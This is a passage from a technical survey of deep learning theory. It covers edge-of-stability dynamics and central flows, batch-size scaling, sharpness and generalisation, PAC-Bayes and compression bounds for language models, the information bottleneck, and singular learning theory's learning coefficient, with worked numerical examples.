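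Their derivation was heuristic and did not cover momentum, a common technique that adds part of the previous step to each new one. Work in 2026 partly filled both gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime of increasingly sharp valleys in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW, and found that these flows tracked training more closely than flows without oscillation. They also showed how the central flow relates to *rod flow*, a model that treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. Rod flow averages out only the jump from one side of the valley to the other, while the central flow also averages out the slower growth and decay of the oscillation. As a result, the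 central flow misses how the sharpness initially overshoots the stability limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by giving the size of the oscillation its own equation.

None of these models explains why sharpness rises. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), theorists have proved progressive sharpening only in simplified models.

### What the central flow absorbs

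The central flow does well on the three tests of absorption. It includes gradient flow as a special case, it gives the boundary at which gradient flow fails (a sharpness of 2/η), and it makes new predictions about the oscillations, which experiments confirmed. For full-batch training, gradient flow is therefore a subsumed theory, although the general derivation is still not rigorous. When only one direction is at the stability limit, the central flow also nearly reduces to the constrained path of Damian and colleagues.

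The same boundary applies to results that assume gradient flow. The network with two weights and loss (w₁w₂ − 3)² shows how a conservation law can fail there. At any solution, its sharpness is 2(w₁² + w₂²). Gradient flow from (0.1, 2) leads to about (1.27, 2.37), where the sharpness is 14.4. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.15 cannot settle at that solution, because the sharpness exceeds the limit of 13.3. Gradient flow conserves w₂² − w₁², and no other positive solution has the same value of this quantity, so it must change for training to settle at a different positive solution.

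An older correction to gradient flow adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Cohen and colleagues found that this makes the flow slightly more accurate below the stability limit but fails at the edge of stability.

The central flow does not incorporate the solutions for linear networks or the kernel theory's formula for test error. It takes the loss surface as given, so it cannot predict which features a network will learn or how well it will generalise without information about the architecture and data.

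### Why the learning rate should grow with the batch size

Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of B examples. The estimate equals the full gradient plus noise. If the noise from one example has variance v, averaging over B examples reduces the variance to v/B.

Now consider k steps over a region where the gradient g is nearly constant. The systematic movement is kηg, and the random movement has variance kη²v/B. Writing t for kη turns these into tg and t(η/B)v. For the same systematic progress, the amount of noise therefore depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. With g and v both equal to 1:

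| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Systematic movement | Variance of random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.0004 |

The first two rows describe the same random process, but the larger batch needs half as many steps. This gives the scaling rule that an engineer who doubles the batch size should also double the learning rate. Theorists usually make this argument with a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random motion to gradient flow. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026), for example, uses an equation in which the learning rate and batch size together set a noise "temperature".

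The rule should work only while the learning rate multiplied by the curvature is small. The equation does not include this limit, because without noise it reduces to gradient flow, which is stable however high the curvature. Suppose an engineer raises the batch size from 100 to 1,600 and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.16. The equation gives the same noise as before, but the largest curvature at which full-batch training is stable falls from 200 to 12.5.

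### The edge of stability with small batches

With small batches, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilisation argument to explain this. The balance between the two forces still requires x² to average 2α/β. But noise now adds to x² at every step, so the oscillation reaches that size at a lower curvature. If σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, the sharpness should settle below the limit by

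ηβσᵤ² / 4α

They measured the effect on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200:

| Network | Sharpness with full batches | Sharpness with batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 |

Because σᵤ² is proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size should double the gap between small-batch and full-batch sharpness. In the fully connected network, halving it multiplied the gap by about 2.4. This supports the mechanism, but the absolute values the formula predicts are harder to test because they depend heavily on how one measures α.

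The bookkeeping argument leads to the same conclusion. Batch noise adds to the loss at each step on average, so the curvature along the steps must be lower for the total to balance.

Another approach is to look for a quantity that does settle at 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proposes *batch sharpness*, the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that, with momentum coefficient m, batch sharpness settles at 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones. For a learning rate of 0.01 and the common choice m = 0.9, these limits are 20 and 380. Momentum therefore favours flatter regions with small batches and sharper ones with large batches.

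Schmid and Murray (2026) present the most general of these extensions in *Stochastic learning flow*. They consider many copies of a network, each trained on different random batches, and derive equations for the average and covariance of the copies' weights. With full batches, the equations recover self-stabilisation and the central flow. With small batches, the equations also include the noise that depends on η/B, so they could eventually include both the central flow and the older stochastic equations as special cases.

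The evidence so far comes from two very small networks, a linear network with eight weights and a classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In the classifier, the equations predicted the total variance of the weights to within 10 per cent at low and moderate noise. They failed at higher noise, apparently because a few extreme copies dominated the variance, whereas the derivation assumes a Gaussian distribution.

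### Do flat minima generalise better?

Sharpness has also been used to explain generalisation. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that solutions in flat regions of the loss perform better on new data. The usual intuition is that the test loss resembles the training loss but is slightly shifted. A shift of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 10 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1², or 0.05. At a curvature of 1,000, the same shift raises it by 5. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches led to sharper solutions with higher test error, which seemed to support the idea.

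Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that a network's sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same. In the network with two weights, the solutions (1.73, 1.73), (1, 3) and (0.1, 30) all compute 3x and so have the same test error, but their sharpness is 12, 20 and 1,800. ReLU neurons have the same rescaling symmetry, so rescaling can also make a ReLU network's solutions arbitrarily sharp.

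*Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the difficulty to the Bayesian argument behind flat minima. That argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions over the weights differ. The divergence does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the weights, but flatness does. The objection therefore applies to a particular measure of flatness, and not to other measures of the geometry around a solution, such as the learning coefficient of singular learning theory.

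Flatter solutions could still generalise better among those that training reaches, since gradient descent might never produce the artificial ones. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested this with measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. These measures correlated well with generalisation in some narrow settings, such as one type of image network trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of data augmentations. The correlation disappeared across all the models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers even within groups trained in similar ways. The study advises against the general claim that flatter minima generalise better, because the relationship depends on the data, the type of model and the initial weights.

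The theory of the edge of stability helps explain part of the older observation that large learning rates and small batches lead to flatter solutions and often to lower test error. But these settings also change the whole path of training, so flatness may be a side effect rather than the cause of the improvement. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation, and the central flow does not establish a connection.

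## Generalisation bounds and compression

Sharpness is an unreliable guide to generalisation, so theorists need another way to tell which trained networks will do well on new data. Statisticians have long used generalisation bounds, proven upper limits on the gap between test error and training error. Bounds based on everything a network could represent are useless for deep networks, but those based on how briefly the trained network can be described work much better, even for large language models. They do not explain why training produces networks with short descriptions.

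### Uniform convergence

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on the sample by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, the gap is below 4.8 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence.

This reasoning fails for a trained network, because training chooses the function after seeing the examples. If 1,000 people each guess the outcome of ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, but that person is no better than the others at predicting the next toss. Classical learning theory deals with this problem by limiting the gap for every function in a class at once, so that the limit holds whichever function training picks. Theorists call this uniform convergence. For a class of N functions, adding up the N probabilities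 of failure gives

gap ≤ √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the formula limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning it is true but excludes nothing.

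More refined measures avoid counting every setting. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points in the plane in every way, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3 however many digits their coefficients have. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best-fitting function in the class matches random labels.

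### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested directly whether standard networks can match random labels. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained the networks without changing any hyperparameters. These are the results for a small version of the Inception image network, which has 1.65 million parameters:

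| Labels | Data augmentation and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly, and its test accuracy was no better than chance. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

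This experiment undermines any explanation based on the capacity of the whole class of functions. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is close to its maximum, so the corresponding bound is vacuous. Bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous too. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels to n examples with d inputs each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters are enough.

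The experiment also undermines *uniform stability* as an explanation of generalisation. Uniform stability limits how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced. This limit depends on the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network with 86 per cent test accuracy from the one with 10 per cent. Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, cannot be the main explanation either, because the first network generalised well without it.

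However, the experiment does not rule out complexity measures that depend on the function that training produces. After 2016, many theorists therefore tried to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their initial values.

### Why a smaller class is not enough

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the amount of data grows. They trained fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training examples by a wide margin. Test error fell with the number of examples m as m^(−0.43), while two leading bounds grew as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error fell to 30 per cent of what it had been, but the bounds became 6.6 times larger.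 The weights moved further from their starting point when there were more examples. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of a smaller hypothesis class can help. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label, +1 or −1, and a very large number that contain only random noise. A linear classifier takes one gradient step from zero weights, which adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights therefore contain both the signal and the noise from every training example.

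With 100 examples and 100,000 noise coordinates, the two parts contribute roughly these amounts to the score for the correct class:

| Input | Contribution of signal | Contribution of noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | Correct |
| New example | 4 | Between −2 and 2, usually | Almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | Wrong |

The classifier generalises almost perfectly, because the stored noise rarely resembles the noise in a new example. But it misclassifies every example in a dataset made by reversing the sign of the noise in its training set. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original.

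Uniform convergence requires the gap between training and test error to be small for every learned function on every typical dataset. The bound therefore has to cover each classifier on its own reversed dataset, where the classifier gets every example wrong, so it is nearly vacuous even if the class contains only functions that the algorithm learns and that have tiny test errors.

A neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the resulting points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training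 data.

Their result is stronger than that of Zhang and colleagues because it covers bounds tailored to the algorithm and the data. In these settings it also covers PAC-Bayes bounds (introduced below) for the original network. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation, or bounds for a modified network. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound does not carry over to the original classifier.

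### Bounds from short descriptions

A bound can penalise functions with long descriptions instead of treating all functions in a class alike. Before seeing the data, one chooses a code that assigns each function h a string of L(h) bits. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no string is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all functions is at most 1.

Now allow the guarantee for each function to fail with probability δ2^(−L(h)). The total probability of any failure is at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

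test error ≤ training error + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Only the description of the chosen function appears in the formula, so the class can be as large as one likes. With a million examples and 99 per cent confidence, the limits are:

| Length of description | Largest gap between test and training error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 5.9 percentage points |
| 100,000 bits | 18.6 points |
| 1 million bits | 58.9 points |
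| 10 million bits | 186 points (vacuous) |

A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to store directly. The bound is useful only if someone can compress the network to a small fraction of that size without increasing its training error much.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea from a single function to a probability distribution. One fixes a *prior* distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, then chooses another distribution, Q, after training. A standard version of the bound is

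average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is tighter if Q can be broad, because there is then no need to specify every digit of the weights. Suppose P spreads one weight evenly between −1 and 1, and any value in an interval of width 0.01 works equally well. Choosing Q to cover that interval costs ln 200, or 7.6 bits, compared with 32 bits to store the weight exactly.

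### Guarantees for language models

These bounds are hard to apply to text because the tokens in a document are not independent, and because a language model's loss on a single token has no upper limit, since the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first meaningful bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with random guesses, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. But a model has far more parameters than its training set has documents, so they had to compress the models so heavily that they wrote poor text.

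*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens rather than documents as data points. Its bound compares the loss on each token with the average loss if the token were drawn again after the same preceding text. This allowed milder compression and gave meaningful bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model people used in practice. However, the guarantee is narrower, since it covers new continuations of the training texts rather than entirely new documents.

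Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of computation. They compressed the models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Their limit on the gap is

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss

Here C is approximately the size of the compressed model in bits, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. For a typical model with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss below about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing.

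Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound for the open Pythia models, with 4 bits per parameter and 99 per cent confidence. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. Across the others, the bound improved as the models grew. The improvement came from the smaller terms in the bound, because the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. The bound is still loose, since the real generalisation gap is extremely small when a model sees each text only once or a few times.

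In 2026, researchers found a much shorter way to describe a trained model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a "student" model by the choices made during its training:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained students and the same random number generator.
2. The student generates candidate training texts.
3. A "teacher" model trained on real data selects one, and the sender transmits only its position in the list.
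4. Both sides train their copy of the student on that text and repeat the process.

If the teacher and student agree, encoding the choice takes almost no bits. If the teacher gives a text eight times the probability that the student does, encoding it takes about three bits. The total number of bits therefore depends on how much the student has to learn from the teacher, not on the number of parameters.

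For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues needed only about one bit per parameter. In the formula above, going from four bits to one reduces the largest term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. Their bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit compression with no loss of accuracy. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, correctly indicating that the model gradually overfits. A limitation is that the code describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately.

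These bounds are consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's result. They apply to compressed or retrained models, and compression may remove the irregularities that make uniform convergence fail. Language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter lack the spare capacity of the image networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, so bounds for these models are weaker evidence of how overparameterised networks generalise.

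### Soft inductive biases

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on several of these bounds, argues that theories from before the deep learning era already explain much of what seems puzzling about overparameterised networks. Wilson distinguishes *restriction* biases, which exclude some functions altogether, from *soft* biases, which keep all functions available but prefer some to others.

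A high-degree polynomial is a simple example. Suppose training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰. The polynomial therefore fits data on a straight line with a straight line, and uses higher powers only if lower powers fit the data poorly. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty learns simple patterns well and can also fit pure noise perfectly.

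This is *benign overfitting*, in which a model that can fit noise still generalises well on structured data. A Gaussian process, which is closely related to kernel regression, also reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues when some CIFAR-10 labels were random. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit random labels.

Description-length bounds also distinguish real learning from memorisation. A network that has memorised random labels from ten classes must contain about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) per example, so no code can describe it much more briefly. The bound on the generalisation gap is then at least 107 percentage points for any number of examples, which is correctly vacuous. For true labels, Wilson cites a 2022 bound that guarantees a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for a network with millions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues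 had concluded that no known formal measure made such networks simple, but Wilson replies that compressed size does.

Wilson explains double descent in a similar way. Kernel theory already accounts for the peak in test error through its overfitting factor, while Wilson addresses models that grow past the size at which they can fit the data perfectly. As they grow, flatter, more compressible solutions make up an increasing share of the many with the same training error. Wilson measures this with the *effective dimensionality* of the loss, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a constant. This is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. In both an image network and a linear model, effective dimensionality rose until the model could fit the data, then fell along with the test error.

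Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and names three features that are relatively distinctive of neural networks:

- **Representation learning.** Most other models combine fixed features, but a network learns which inputs to treat as similar. Photographs of two faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, yet a network trained to predict the angle can represent them similarly.
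- **Broad usefulness.** The same architecture works for text, images and many other kinds of data. Large transformers can also learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights.
- **Mode connectivity.** Independently trained networks often end at solutions connected by simple curves of almost zero training loss, although the networks along such a curve make different predictions.

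Wilson's argument refutes the claim that benign overfitting and double descent contradict all existing theory. It is less successful as an explanation of deep learning, because it leaves open how networks learn representations, which kernel theory also fails to explain.

### Why training finds compressible solutions

A critic can object that a bound certifies a solution without explaining how training found it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PAC-Bayes bound depends only on the prior and the solution's performance, and does not constrain the procedure that selects the solution. Researchers measure the compressed size after training, so the theory does not predict it. Finzi and colleagues similarly concede that their own argument from training curves "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

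Wilson's partial answer is that, in large networks, compressible solutions that generalise well may occupy far more of parameter space than those that overfit. Almost any method that finds a low training loss would then find a good solution. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole dataset did nearly as well as small-batch training. In others, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. According to Wilson, the optimiser's biases can help generalisation but are not necessary for it. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

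The physicist Ard Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, presents a more specific version of the volume argument. Choosing a network's weights at random gives some functions far more often than others, and the probability of a function tends to fall exponentially as its complexity rises. If P(S) is the probability that a random network fits all m training labels, a PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error to roughly

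[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples in two classes, and random weights fit the true labels with probability e^(−1000). The bound on the error is then about 10 per cent. Random weights would typically fit random labels with a probability of about 2^(−10,000), which gives a bound of 69 per cent, worse than guessing. Estimates of this bound were fairly close to the errors of trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and rose as researchers randomised more of the labels. Singular learning theory also derives a measure of complexity, the learning coefficient, from Bayesian probabilities.

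This supports the volume argument but does not settle it. The bound strictly applies only to random sampling of the weights, so its success for gradient descent is an empirical finding. Sampling weights until they fit is practical only for very small training sets, because the probability of a fit can be as low as e^(−1000). The estimates of P(S) rely on infinitely wide networks with fixed features, so they leave out feature learning and cannot explain the advantage over fixed kernels that Vyas and colleagues measured.

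The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a preference for simple functions helps only if the data are simple. MNIST images, for example, have 784 pixels but vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Some networks, such as deep tanh networks with very large initial weights, have no such preference.

### The information bottleneck

In the information bottleneck theory, training itself could cause compression. The theory concerns how much information each layer keeps about the input, rather than the length of the network's description. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that it could serve as a general theory of deep learning.

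The theory uses *mutual information*, I(X;T), which measures how many bits one learns about X by observing T. Suppose the input X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns. A layer T that identifies the exact pattern has 12 bits of information about X. If it reveals only which of 64 equally large groups the pattern belongs to, it has 6 bits. An ideal layer would discard everything about the input that does not help to predict the label Y. The information bottleneck expresses this as minimising

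I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets the importance of prediction relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer held about the input and the labels during training. They used small tanh networks with 12-bit inputs and at most 12 neurons per hidden layer, trained from 50 random starting points. To calculate the information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the labels in a short *fitting* phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer *compression* phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the random motion of small-batch training, and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting.

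*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) reproduced the compression phase with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, whose information about the input only increased during training.

They explained the difference with a single hidden neuron, h = tanh(wx), whose input x follows a normal distribution. With 30 bins, the measured information depends on the weight w as follows:

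| Weight w | Measured information about the input |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| Extremely large | 1 bit |

With a small weight, the outputs fill only a few bins near zero. A moderate weight spreads them across all the bins, and a very large one pushes nearly all of them into the two end bins, near −1 and 1. Training increases the weights, so the measured information first rises and then falls. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit on its output, so its measured information keeps rising.

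The true mutual information does not change. Without added noise, the tanh neuron's output determines its input exactly, so the mutual information is infinite for any nonzero weight. The finite values come from the bins, which are not part of the network.

The claims that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, and that compression causes generalisation, also failed to hold in general. Saxe and colleagues found similar compression under full-batch training, which lacks this randomness. They also found networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed without generalising well.

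Later measurements have been mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compress from some starting points but not others, and that some other activation functions without an upper limit also produce compression. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in convolutional networks, even with tanh. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one group observed compression in ReLU networks on MNIST only with weight decay. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study that found both phases in the image network VGG16. Networks that are invertible by design are a counterexample to the strict theory because, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes, they cannot discard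 any information about their input.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) tries to repair the theory with a new measure based on synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination. It reports clear compression phases in many cases where the original measure shows none. But the original theory's most important claim was that compression causes generalisation, and finding a quantity that falls during training does not show this.

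A more modest claim about compression still has support. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks inputs with relevant and irrelevant parts, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. This happened while the networks were fitting the labels, with no separate compression phase, and total information about the input could still increase. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) connects measured compression with clustering, in which a network's representations of similar inputs move closer together. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes evidence that representations in image networks first expand and then shrink in dimension from layer to layer, and that a lower dimension in the late layers tends to accompany better generalisation. Researchers can measure these geometric properties without choosing bins,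 but the evidence is correlational and does not amount to a general theory.

Another version of the theory applies the bottleneck to the weights instead of the layers. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites work by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto that uses this approach to prevent overfitting by limiting how much information the weights contain about the training data. With the best choice of prior P, that information equals the average of KL(Q‖P) over possible training sets, so this version fits within PAC-Bayes theory.

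## Singular learning theory

Several explanations of generalisation propose that simple solutions occupy more volume in parameter space than complicated ones, so training finds them more easily. Singular learning theory makes this idea precise for Bayesian statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and collaborators have used algebraic geometry to develop the theory over more than two decades. It measures a model's complexity with a number called the learning coefficient, which can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests. The theorems concern Bayesian inference, and nobody has proved that they carry over to networks trained by gradient descent.

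### Why the classical formula fails

Bayesian learning does not select a single set of weights w. It starts from a prior density φ(w) and, after n examples, gives each w a posterior density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)). Here Lₙ is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. To find how much posterior probability a region of parameter space holds, theorists calculate its free energy,

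F = −ln ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral covers that region. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 3, it holds about 20 times as much probability.

Classical statistics assumes a *regular* model, in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change of parameters affects the predictions to first order. The loss then forms a bowl around its minimum, and the posterior approaches a Gaussian. The data determine each of the d parameters to within about 1/√n, so the volume of plausible parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2). Taking the negative logarithm gives

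F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) ln n

where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter vector. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC (the usual definition doubles both terms). Statisticians use it to choose between models, because the second term penalises extra parameters.

Neural networks break both assumptions. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x with the target 3x, every pair of weights whose product is 3 fits the target exactly. The loss is flat along this curve, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there. The next term in the classical expansion is half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is minus infinity here. Some researchers add a small constant to the eigenvalues to avoid this. Jesse Hoogland argues in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* that the zero directions matter for understanding the network and should not be hidden.

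Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that solutions differ in how many flat directions they have and in how these directions meet. He calls this property degeneracy, and considers symmetry too narrow to describe it. If every solution had the same flat directions, a change of coordinates could remove them.

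### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces the bowl with a more general law. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose average loss over the whole data distribution is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as a number of bits: halving an already small tolerance ε takes about λ more bits to specify the solution.

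The posterior concentrates on parameters whose excess loss is below about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n therefore leads to Watanabe's free-energy formula,

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder

where w₀ is an optimal parameter vector and the remainder stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model, V(ε) is the volume of an ellipsoid, which is proportional to ε^(d/2). This means that λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the BIC.

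The two-weight network shows the difference if the correct output is 0 instead of 3. With x = 1, the squared error is w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes. The table compares this loss with three others, for weights between −1 and 1. The last column gives λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n for 10,000 examples.

| Loss | Share of square with loss below 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | λ | m | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
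| w₁² + w₂² (regular) | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 | 9.2 |
| w₁² | 10% | 1% | ½ | 1 | 4.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | 33% | 5.6% | ½ | 2 | 2.4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 53% | 19% | ¼ | 1 | 2.3 |

For 10,000 examples, ln n is 9.2 and ln ln n is 2.2. The product loss has a penalty of ½ × 9.2 − 2.2 = 2.4, compared with 9.2 for the regular model with the same number of parameters. All else being equal, this difference of 6.8 makes the product solution about 900 times as probable. The ln ln n term comes from the point where the two lines of solutions cross. For a fixed number of parameters, the network's complexity depends on the data. If the correct product is 3, the solutions form smooth curves that never cross, so m is 1 and the penalty is 4.6.

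For more complicated losses, theorists use a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees coordinates u in which the excess loss is locally a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ), and the volume element is a product of powers uⱼ^(hⱼ) times a positive factor. The coefficient λ is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that give this value. For w₁²w₂², both coordinates give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, they give ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

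Finding suitable coordinates is difficult, and exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network, of which deep linear networks are the most realistic. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds at the singular solutions.

### Jumps in the posterior

Each minimum of the loss has its own *local* learning coefficient, which measures how the volume shrinks around that point. The formula then describes a competition between solutions. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are:

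| Examples | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 124.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 946.1 |

With little data, almost all the posterior probability lies near A, which is simpler but less accurate. At about 2,300 examples, it moves rapidly to B. Theorists call this a phase transition, by analogy with freezing and boiling. In a regular model, the posterior instead narrows steadily around one point.

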